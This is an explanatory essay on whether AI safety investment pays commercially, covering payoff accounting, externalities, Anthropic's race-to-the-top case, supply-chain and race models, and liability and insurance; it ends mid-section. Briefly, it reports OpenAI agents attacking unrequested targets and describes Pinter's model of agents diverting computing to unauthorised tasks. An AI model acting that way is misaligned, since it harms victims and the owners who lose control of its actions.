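# Does Investment in AI Safety Pay Off Commercially? The Evidence

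## What counts as safety investment and what counts as paying off

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) spend on making their systems less likely to cause harm. Its commercial payoff is the resulting gain in the company's profit or value, net of all costs. Much of AI policy depends on whether that payoff is usually positive. If it is, companies that seek profit will invest in safety without being required to. Otherwise, someone else, such as a government, a court or perhaps an insurer, has to make them invest, or the public has to hope for companies that are willing to earn less than they could.

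People in the industry have argued both sides of whether safety investment pays off. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company set out to show that a developer can build carefully and still succeed commercially. He also warned in the essay that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, likewise warns that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. The question is hard to settle partly because "safety" and "paying off" each cover several things.

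### Four kinds of safety investment

Reliability for the user is the kind of safety investment closest to ordinary product quality. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy (2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice to a customer asking about cancellation terms, which damages the agency's reputation. The agency can train the model further on its own data or pay the model's supplier to do it. Either way, the agency pays for the improvement and would itself have suffered from the error.

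Safeguards against misuse protect people other than the customer, so a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet gets nothing in return for their cost. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run additional programs, called classifiers, on some of its models to detect and block outputs related to biological weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei put their cost at close to 5% of total inference costs in some models (inference is running a finished model to answer requests) and acknowledged that they cut into the company's margins. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on computing for inference in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Five percent of that spending would be $135 million, or 3% of revenue. The actual cost in 2025 must have been smaller, because the classifiers ran for only part of the year and not every model incurred the full 5%.

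Research on catastrophic risk concerns harm on the scale of mass death or the loss of human control over AI. Much of it is alignment research, which tries to make a model's behaviour match what people intend. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic was already paying their salaries, so it mainly gives up the work they would have done on new capabilities.

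Restraint is safety investment in which a company forgoes sales by delaying a model, limiting access to it or refusing a use. Anthropic, for example, put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). No budget lists the revenue lost through restraint, and outsiders can only guess at the amount.

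These kinds overlap. A filter against biological weapons that also blocks a legitimate biologist costs the company a sale, so it is partly restraint. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is both more useful and less dangerous. The distinctions still matter, because evidence about one kind is of little use in judging another. Proof that customers pay extra for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes would not show that a company gains by holding a model back.

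### The payoff account

Six items decide whether a safety investment pays, three of them gains and three of them costs:

Commercial payoff = (extra margin and sales + expected losses avoided + savings on staff and capital) − (direct cost + cost of delay + profit lost with departing buyers)

Extra margin and sales come from buyers who pay or buy more because they trust the product. An expected loss is the probability of an accident multiplied by what it would cost the company in lawsuits, fines and lost business. A company saves on staff if good people will work for less because they think it responsible, and on capital if investors accept a lower return because they think it less risky. Among the costs, direct cost covers salaries, computing and testing. The cost of delay is the profit the product would have earned during the wait, plus the value of any customers rivals sign up in that time.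 The last item covers buyers who leave because the model refuses their requests, responds too slowly or costs too much.

A hypothetical company spends $50 million on safety. The spending makes its product more attractive, which adds $20 million of margin. An accident would cost the company $1 billion, and the spending cuts the chance of one from 4% to 2%, so the expected loss falls from $40 million to $20 million. If the other items are zero, the company has gained $40 million for $50 million and is $10 million worse off. If the same accident would also do $1 billion of harm to people outside the company, and the company had to pay for that too, the spending would save it another $20 million and leave it $10 million better off.

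| Item (millions of dollars) | Company pays only its own losses | Company also pays for harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Extra margin | +20 | +20 |
| Company's own expected loss avoided | +20 | +20 |
| Expected harm to outsiders avoided | 0 | +20 |
| Direct cost | −50 | −50 |
| Payoff | −10 | +10 |

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the spending cut the chance of the accident to 1% instead of 2%, the company would break even without paying anything to outsiders. If it cut the chance only to 3%, the company would lose $20 million. When an accident has hardly ever happened, no one can estimate its probability to within a percentage point, so an executive can usually find a defensible figure to justify either approving or refusing the spending.

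The company's own wealth matters as well. A business worth $500 million cannot lose $1 billion. It goes bankrupt, and its creditors and victims bear the rest. For such a company the fall from 4% to 2% is worth only $10 million, and the payoff in the first column drops to −$20 million. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts judgment-proofness among the main reasons why the threat of lawsuits can fail to produce enough care. (Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance business with an interest in the subject.)

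### Harm that falls on outsiders

The $20 million that separates the two columns is an externality: a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not enter the seller's profit. Economists call what the company itself gets from its spending the private return, and what everyone together gets the social return. In the example the private return is negative and the social return is positive, so a company that looks only at profit will turn down spending that would leave people as a whole better off. It would not have to bear all of the outsiders' losses to change its mind. At half of them it breaks even. (A full social account would need other corrections. It would leave out, for instance, any part of the extra margin that the company merely took from competitors.)

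AI has already caused harms of this sort. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the harm falls on someone who has no dealings with the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this case to illustrate a market failure. Businesses can be victims too. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that no one had asked them to attack, in an episode now named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei described the economic damage as minimal but thought a more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe.

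The law can close part of the gap by letting victims sue. It is uncertain how much of the gap this closes for AI, because a victim may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and the developer, the maker of the application and the user may each have contributed. Trout finds that market forces add to the pressure of liability mainly where the accident hurts customers, who can take their business elsewhere, rather than outsiders, who have no purchases to withdraw. Company documents reflect the same division. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, devoted that many words to risks for investors and very little to risks for everyone else. The description is fair, but a prospectus exists to inform investors, whose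 losses are the ones counted in the first column.

An externality can arise even when the company is among the potential victims. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents, and the agents divert some of it to tasks their owners never authorised. As total diversion rises, so does the probability of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. Every owner would suffer from that loss, but one firm's investment barely changes its probability, so each owner ignores its own contribution to the risk. In an extension of the model, owners can pay for checks on their agents, and Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to these checks can raise human welfare. The result is theoretical. When Pinter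 asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, their central estimates implied that the common risk adds little to diversion for now, though the reasoning about incentives does not depend on those estimates.

Externalities can also be benefits. A company that discovers a better way to align models and publishes it helps rivals that paid nothing for the research. Trout argues that these spillovers, together with the high fixed cost of the research, lead companies to do too little of it. Tsoy reaches a similar result for a single supplier whose AI model several businesses use. The supplier's safety training helps all of them, and the supplier recovers its money through the fees it negotiates. In the version of Tsoy's economic model with subscription fees, a supplier with bargaining power of one half keeps only 50 cents of each extra dollar that its training creates for the businesses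 and itself to share, but it bears the whole cost of the training.

### What buyers can see

Extra margin from safety depends on buyers being able to tell a safer product from a less safe one, and often they cannot. A credence good is a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it, such as car repair and much medical treatment. A chatbot's reliability is partly visible in use, since a travel agency soon hears about wrong answers on cancellations. Protection against rare disasters is much closer to a credence good. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 requests, a customer who makes 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, and so probably cannot tell it from a model that never fails. Sellers know more than buyers because they have their own test results, but they still know less than an aircraft maker would. Researchers cannot yet give quantified assurances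 that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Companies find it hard to charge for safety that buyers cannot see, and careless competitors can advertise it just as heavily.

### Why research on corporate responsibility comes in

A direct test of whether safety pays would compare AI companies' safety spending with their later profits. Hardly any such research exists, and the data for it are poor. Epoch AI, for example, divides AI companies' spending into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and a remainder, with no separate entry for safety. Published papers cannot replace the missing spending data. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a forum post, worked from public data, but one commenter objected that the companies publish little of their work on their most advanced models, so outsiders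 cannot tell what share goes to safety.

Research on corporate social responsibility (CSR) is the nearest large body of evidence. CSR is what a company does for society or the environment beyond what the law requires, such as cutting pollution below the legal limit. For about fifty years, scholars have compared it with financial performance, measured by accounting returns (profit relative to assets or sales), share returns, or market value relative to assets. These measures can give different results. A safety investment may lower this year's profit but raise the share price if investors expect it to prevent later losses. Many other factors also affect these measures. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, but a single day's rise is not enough to identify the cause. Over longer periods, endogeneity is also a problem, because profitable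 companies can afford to spend more on CSR.

The comparison with CSR is most useful for the items about reputation. Jobseekers, investors and corporate buyers may respond to a company's good name in much the same way whether it comes from clean factories or careful AI development. The comparison is weaker for costs. A refinery that cuts its emissions still sells the same petrol on the same day, whereas a safeguard may change what an AI model will do for a customer, and a delay may let a rival take the lead.

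The companies differ as well. CSR studies mostly examine established businesses with long records of profits and share prices. Anthropic was heading for an operating loss of about $5.2 billion in 2025, before interest, tax and depreciation, and its shares began trading only on 19 November 2026.

The analogy is weakest for the largest harms. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. No past record of corporate profits includes an event of that size, so averages from those records can't show what preventing one is worth. The company's own accounts wouldn't show it either, because a company's losses are limited to what it has.

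## The case that safety pays

Anthropic's founders base their case largely on what customers ask for. *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* (December 2025) quotes Amodei, the company's president, as saying, "No one says, 'We want a less safe product.'" She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to the crash-test results a carmaker releases. At Stanford in 2026, an interviewer asked her how a safety company copes with the need for revenue. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said, explaining that most of the revenue comes from businesses, which dislike risk and don't want a model that invents facts or produces harmful answers (transcript in McDowell 2026).

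Anthropic promises business customers fewer public-relations crises, less downtime and a lower chance of fines in its sales brochure, *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*. The customer avoids those losses, but Anthropic profits only if customers pay more or leave a competitor. Kahn reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the emphasis on safety was helping the company win large businesses as customers.

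Much of this safety work is also ordinary product work. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research and made models more helpful. Even *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay that criticizes the founders' wider argument, accepts that unreliable models upset customers and that once one company fixes the problem, competition pushes the others to fix it too.

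Daniela Amodei said at Stanford that safety and business had been completely in line until recently, but that AI models were now improving so fast that "the tension is about time". Customers wanted Anthropic's new Mythos-class model, but the company was holding it back because it did not yet understand the risks well enough. Her argument that safety pays is strongest for reliability, which customers pay for and enjoy, and weakest when safety means withholding a product they want.

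### The race to the top

Dario Amodei argues that a careful company can also change how its rivals behave, which he calls the "race to the top". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he described the aim as setting things up so that "all of us can be the good guy". In his account, a company adopts a safer practice and does well in the market. Customers, the public and job applicants come to prefer it, so rivals copy the practice to keep up. He said he left OpenAI to found Anthropic partly because a competitor's success persuades people to change far more effectively than an argument with one's boss.

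Amodei's main example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. One of Anthropic's first teams worked on it, and by his account the work had no commercial use for three or four years but did attract recruits. Amodei would ask them to tell the companies they had turned down why they had chosen Anthropic, and soon those companies had interpretability teams too. He thought some rivals were inspired and others feared looking irresponsible by comparison. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he gave a second example, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which commits the company to stricter safeguards as its models become more dangerous. He said Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy and the other companies followed within months.

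Amodei has a stake in this history, and the order of events does not prove causation, since rivals may have had their own reasons. In the same podcast, he recalled that he and his collaborators had worked heavily on interpretability at OpenAI before Anthropic existed.

A safety practice that wins customers stops being an advantage once rivals copy it. Amodei accepts this, saying that when others catch up, Anthropic has to find a new advantage to keep the race going. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and brings the first company to adopt it $15 million a year in extra margin, all from customers who would otherwise have bought from rivals. That company gains $5 million a year. Once every rival has the safeguard, the extra margin disappears, but each company still pays $10 million. Any company that dropped the safeguard would save that $10 million but lose customers worth $15 million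 in margin. Each company is therefore better off keeping it, even though together they earn less than they did before the first one adopted it.

Amodei says it doesn't matter which company wins as long as good practices spread. He doesn't expect the market to achieve this alone, and told the podcast that "surgical regulation" would have to play a part. Fortune (2025) also reported that he advocates regulation alongside the race to the top.

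### Stakeholders, shared value and reputation

Management scholars made similar arguments long before AI companies existed. R. Edward Freeman, in *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984), defined a stakeholder as any group or individual who can affect an organisation's pursuit of its objectives or is affected by it. A company needs customers to buy, employees to work, investors to supply money and communities to tolerate it. Any of them can withdraw, so managers who look after these relationships also protect long-run profit. Amodei's story about recruits fits this reasoning. The commercial argument gives a company less reason to protect people whom it affects but who cannot affect it, such as the victim of a fake sexual image made with its product.

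In *Creating Shared Value* (2011), Michael Porter and Mark Kramer made a more selective case, urging companies to look for projects that both make them more competitive and improve social conditions. A company might design a product for a neglected need, waste less energy, or help its suppliers become more productive. An AI model reliable enough for hospitals to buy would be a good candidate. Porter and Kramer do not say how many of a company's safety projects would meet both aims.

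*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives an exact condition for when a seller will not cheat its buyers. It assumes that sellers care only about money and that the government does not enforce contracts. A seller can cheat by making a low-quality product and charging the price of a good one. Buyers discover this when they use the product, tell everyone else, and never return. The seller therefore stays honest only if the future profit it would lose is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

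Fierce price competition destroys this incentive. If rivals push the price down to the bare cost of making a good product, future sales bring no profit, losing them costs nothing, and every seller cheats. Buyers have to pay a premium for honesty to be worthwhile. In Klein and Leffler's model a seller stays honest as long as

(profit in the period when it cheats) / (profit per period if honest) < (1 + r) / r

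where r is the interest rate per period. At 5% a year the right-hand side is 21. A seller that earns $100 million a year honestly will stay honest unless cheating would bring in more than $2.1 billion in one year. At 25% the right-hand side is only 5, and $500 million is enough to tempt the seller. A company short of cash, or one that expects a rival to overtake it soon, will behave as if its interest rate were high.

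Sellers can strengthen their promise of quality by spending money on things that become worthless if they lose their reputation, such as advertising or an expensive sign. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral. Anthropic's reputation for safety may work the same way, since the company has spent years building it and one scandal could destroy much of it.

The argument works only if buyers learn the quality of what they bought and know whom to blame. Protection against very rare disasters is largely a credence good, meaning buyers can't judge its quality even after purchase, so a developer could skimp on it and go on charging the premium for years. If an accident makes customers distrust AI companies in general, the careless company bears only part of the damage. Klein and Leffler also show that no premium is large enough to keep a seller from cutting quality if everyone knows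 when it will make its last sale. A developer convinced that one decisive AI system would soon end normal competition would have a similar reason to stop caring about repeat business.

### A model of the AI supply chain

Tsoy applies this kind of reasoning to AI with a mathematical model. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing client firms, for example travel agencies that use it to run their chatbots. Events follow in four steps:

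1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. The provider bargains with each client separately over an access fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The clients decide how much to sell, and demand sets the prices.

Tsoy assumes that clients bear the whole cost of accidents, through lost reputation or penalties, so the provider gains from safety only because clients will pay more for a safer model. In an appendix, Tsoy shifts part of these costs to the provider, and safety investment stays the same because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. Adding new liability for the provider increases investment if training can prevent most accidents, but can reduce it if training can't, because the liability makes the whole business less profitable. Whoever bears the costs, harm to outsiders affects safety investment only if a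 court, a regulator or bad publicity makes one of the companies pay for it.

A client with k units of safety-training data behind its chatbot loses bA/k^β to avoidable accidents and pays λk if it supplies all the data itself. The sum of the two is smallest at

k_m = (β·b·A/λ)^(1/(1+β))

- k_m is the client's target for the total amount of useful safety data, including whatever the provider has contributed.
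- β (beta) measures how quickly more data prevents accidents. If β is 1, twice the data halves the avoidable losses.
- b is the accident penalty, the avoidable accident cost on each unit the client sells when k is 1.
- A is the profit the client loses when its cost per unit rises by one dollar. It is larger in a larger market.
- λ (lambda) is what the client pays for one more unit of data.

If β = 1, bA = 400 and λ = 1, the target is the square root of 400, which is 20. The client then spends 20 on training and loses 20 to accidents, for a total of 40. Spending only 10 would raise accident losses to 40, and spending 40 would cut them to 10, but either would bring the total to 50. If the accident penalty b doubles, bA becomes 800 and the target rises to about 28, an increase of only 41%. The penalty would have to quadruple to double the target.

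The formula assumes that accidents become steadily rarer, in a measurable pattern, as training data accumulates. Tsoy therefore limits the model to everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risk. The model also assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful, so no customer leaves because the chatbot refuses a request.

Clients add only the safety that the provider has not already supplied. If the provider's training gives a client 8 units of safety toward a target of 20, the client adds 12. If the provider increases its contribution to 15, the client cuts its own to 5 and the chatbot is as safe as before. Extra work by the provider improves safety only once the provider's contribution exceeds the client's whole target.

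Competition among clients affects that target in two ways. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win customers from other agencies. Those customers are a gain for that agency but not for the agencies as a group, so each agency spends more on safety than would be best for the industry's combined profit, much as the companies in the race to the top did with their $10 million safeguard. But more competitors also leave each agency with less business, which reduces what it gains from a safer chatbot.

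The table uses Tsoy's formulas to compare the two effects. It starts with the example above, in which each client aims for 20, and assumes two clients whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). It then raises the number of clients to five and changes nothing else.

| Target for safety data per client | Two clients | Five clients |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by each client | 20 | 16.5 |
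| Best for the industry's combined profit | 17.3 | 10.8 |
| Best for combined profit plus consumers' gains from buying | 22.9 | 17.1 |

With five clients, each aims for about 50% more safety than the industry would choose if it acted together, but less than each did when there were only two. Stronger competition can raise the target in absolute terms if it comes from close substitutes becoming even more alike. With two clients, this happens once the measure of similarity passes two thirds. None of the rows gives the right amount of safety for society, because even the last one leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

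The table also applies only when the clients are identical. When Tsoy lets them differ, those with larger sales or larger accident penalties have higher targets. There is then no simple formula for the provider's decision, though it generally behaves in a similar way.

The provider has a weaker incentive than the clients because it pays for its training before the bargaining begins and then has to share the gain. With equal bargaining power, it keeps half the gain if it charges subscription fees. It keeps less if it charges by the token (a short piece of text), because per-token fees raise the clients' running costs and reduce their sales. In the five-client example, its share falls to about 43 cents of each extra dollar.

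A provider that keeps half the gain may do much less than half of the training that would be best for the industry. Suppose clients find the provider's general data less useful than their own, so that quadrupling it only doubles its value to them. A provider that charges subscription fees then collects about a quarter of the ideal amount of data. As long as clients are still adding their own training, they make up the difference, so safety doesn't fall, but money is wasted because each client repeats work that the provider could have done once for all of them. Clients would be better off jointly paying the provider to do more, but each one bargains alone.

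If there are enough clients, the provider finds it worthwhile to do all the training itself, and any underinvestment then makes the chatbots less safe. Even then, the provider may not underinvest. Clients in a very competitive market value safety so highly that the fees they are willing to pay can lead the provider to invest more than is best for industry profit.

When several providers compete in Tsoy's model, fees fall, but safety investment stays the same as long as clients find it hard to switch. If clients could switch freely, providers would undercut one another until none earned anything from serving clients, and the providers would leave the market. The model leaves out any race to release a product first, so a provider in it loses no customers by spending an extra six weeks on safety training.

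## The case that competition punishes safety

In a 1970 essay, "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits", the economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument against spending company money on social aims. He argued that managers of a public company work for its shareholders, so a manager who spends more on a good cause than profit requires is spending the shareholders' money. Friedman still expected companies to respect the law and ethical custom, and in an earlier statement of the argument, which Elrick and Thies quote, he ruled out "deception or fraud". The argument applies only to safety spending beyond the point where it raises profit.

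If shareholders accept lower profits for the sake of safety and their company then falls behind, a less careful company may build the most powerful AI instead, and the shareholders will have given up profit for little gain in safety. Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain leaves out this kind of race, but two other models focus almost entirely on it.

### A race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and the team chooses its level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

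A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that cares only about profit and would earn nothing in second place has an enmity of 1, even if it feels no hostility toward its rivals.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins about 60% of the time and 90% of its wins succeed, which raises its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut. Once both are at 0.9, each again wins half the time and its expected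 payoff falls to 0.45, but either team would still gain by cutting again.

A small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to the team. However, the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e·n)

- s is the safety level that every team chooses. If the formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.
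- μ (mu) is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill matters more and cutting corners gains a team less.
- e is enmity.
- n is the number of teams.

In the example, the safety level s is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Each team expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what each would get if both were completely safe. Neither team can do better by raising its own safety alone, because it would lose more from winning fewer races than it would gain from safer wins.

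The formula gives these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

The table contains a zero because every team chooses complete safety when μ is at least e times n. Competition therefore causes a disaster only if cutting corners gives a team a large enough lead, which is more likely with some safety investments than others. A company that delays a model falls behind by the full length of the delay, while one that trains its model to make fewer mistakes may lose little time and end up with a better product.

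Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and stays at 67% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in races where a small advantage largely decides the winner. In less decisive races, public knowledge reduces the danger, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard.

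### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, which is worth a great deal. Safety lowers the chance that AGI leads to a catastrophe but slows the company down. A catastrophe hurts every company, whichever one caused it.

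More companies make the race more dangerous in this model too. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe once someone builds it. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many companies there are. With few companies, extra resources can reduce the danger because some go into safety, but above a critical number of companies they increase it. Limits on computing power, a common proposal for slowing AI, could therefore increase the danger when few companies are competing.

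Above the same critical size, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would hit companies whether or not they raced, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every company $100 billion. If there is no catastrophe, the company that built AGI first gains $50 billion. A company with no rivals would expect to lose $40 billion by building AGI, so it would not build it. Now suppose a rival is certain to go ahead. A company that stays out expects to lose $60 billion, while one that joins with an even chance of building AGI first expects to lose $50 billion. The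 company would therefore join, even if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 67%.

Executives in this position can sincerely warn about AI while building it as fast as possible. They may also want regulation, since a rule that binds every company lets each one slow down without falling behind its competitors. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about the industry's calls for regulation, which he thinks need not be motivated by public spirit.

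### Whether one company's caution slows the others

In the same model, if a company can credibly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Unlike Dario Amodei's race to the top, this effect doesn't depend on customers and recruits preferring the careful company. Rivals slow down because they feel less pressure once one company has slowed. But they have to believe the commitment, and they may not if the company can drop it as soon as it falls behind.

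*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a different model to show that rivals may also speed up when one company slows down. Companies compete for a commercial prize, and each also has a stake that it keeps, win or lose, unless there is a catastrophe. If they all start at the same pace and one slows a little, the others slow too if the prize is more than n(n − 2) times the stake, where n is the number of companies, and speed up if it is less. With two companies the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times the stake for the others to slow, and with five, more than 15 times.

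In Gan's main example, three companies compete for a prize exactly 3 times the stake, so rivals ignore a small slowdown by one company and only partly match a large one. One company's restraint therefore achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. When the companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their combined payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

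The gap is so large because a racing company will delay another month only if doing so greatly reduces the risk. Gan measures the risk as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving profits later. A racing company requires a cut of 8.3 points. About half a point of the difference comes from each company counting only a third of the danger it creates, and the other 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the prize.

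The direction of the results in this scenario is more informative than their size, because the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at an assumed speed. When Gan makes every company raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%, partly because the companies respond by racing faster.

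Companies in all these models choose their pace once and stick to it, whereas real companies can watch each other and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either company's AI gets ahead of that research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer in their interest, and the leader pauses at some point to let safety research catch up. At risk levels in between, either racing or pausing can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

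Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. If the rival can see the company speed up, it can do the same, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. Armstrong and his co-authors found that ignorance was safer, but the results differ because teams in their model never get a second move and so cannot respond.

An experiment with human players fits both the pessimistic and the hopeful models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on their opponent's previous choice as well as their own taste for risk, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. However, the game was simplified, and participants had no customers to lose or reputation to protect.

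### When the harm is larger than the company

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies slow down only because a disaster would end their own profits. If they also cared about losses to the rest of society, restraint would be easier to sustain. Lawsuits are supposed to make companies care about such losses, but they work poorly against judgment-proof companies, which could cause more harm than they can pay for. Even a very large company is judgment-proof if the possible harm exceeds its assets. Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out that a legal cap on liability has the same effect as a shortage of assets.

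A hypothetical AI company is worth $400 billion and has a model that could cause $5 trillion of harm. A $10 billion safety measure would cut the probability of that harm by one percentage point. Society's expected saving is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, which is five times the cost. The company's expected saving is only 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion, because it would go bankrupt after paying $400 billion. It therefore declines to buy the measure. Higher damages would not change that decision, since the company already could not pay them in full. The measure would have to cut the probability by 2.5 percentage points for the company to break even.

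A company's incentive also depends on the type of precaution. A safeguard that reduced the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would be worth nothing to the company, because it would go bankrupt in either case, even though the reduction would be enormously valuable to society.

Steven Shavell analyzed the general problem in *The judgment proof problem* (1986). Under strict liability, where an injurer pays for any harm it causes, it takes too little care if its assets are smaller than the harm. A negligence rule, where it pays only if it was careless, can work better. Suppose courts regard the $10 billion measure as reasonable care, and the probability of the harm without it is 3%. Taking the measure would free the company from all liability, saving it an expected 3% of $400 billion, or $12 billion, so it would take the measure. If the probability were 2%, the expected saving would be only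 $8 billion, and the company would not take it. A negligence rule also requires courts to know what reasonable care is, which is hard when developers themselves can't say how likely their models are to fail.

Insurance could cover the rest of the harm, but the company has little reason to buy it. If it insured for the full $5 trillion, 92% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have had to bear. Trout therefore proposes making insurance against catastrophic AI risks compulsory, so that insurers would demand minimum precautions from every developer and none could get ahead by skipping them. But Shavell (2005) pointed out in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to encourage care if insurers can observe how careful a company is, and weakens the incentive if they can't. Insurers would therefore need to be able to judge an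 AI company's safety work, which is difficult even for specialists.

### Market failure and the evidence for it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists competition and unclear liability among the market failures that make AI risks hard to manage. According to the report, companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace. The report adds that countries can face the same problem. Governments increasingly see AI as strategically important, and may hesitate to adopt safety measures that could slow their own developers if they think other countries will not do the same. A national law can stop domestic companies from undercutting one another on safety, but it does not cover their foreign rivals.

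Bengio and his co-authors write that companies investing heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", but they don't estimate how much market share such companies lose. Some of the facts they report suggest that competition doesn't eliminate every precaution. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures without being legally required to, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, their own policies on which safeguards to apply as models become more dangerous. However, publishing a policy costs far less than holding back a model. Bengio and his co-authors also found only limited evidence that voluntary measures work over the long term, and too little incident reporting to tell how consistently companies apply them.

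## The case that safety pays only under certain conditions

Both arguments can be right, but about different companies and different kinds of safety investment. Research on corporate social responsibility (CSR) reached a similar position after a long dispute. *Economic Perspectives on Corporate Social Responsibility* (Kitzmueller and Shimshack, 2012), a review of that research, concluded that responsible conduct is compatible with maximizing profit for at least some firms.

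### Responsibility as a product feature

Abagail McWilliams and Donald Siegel gave the best-known version of this argument in 2001. They treat corporate responsibility as a product feature, like growing vegetables without pesticides. Some buyers want it, and it costs money to supply. Each company therefore has an ideal level of responsibility, which its managers can find by comparing costs and benefits.

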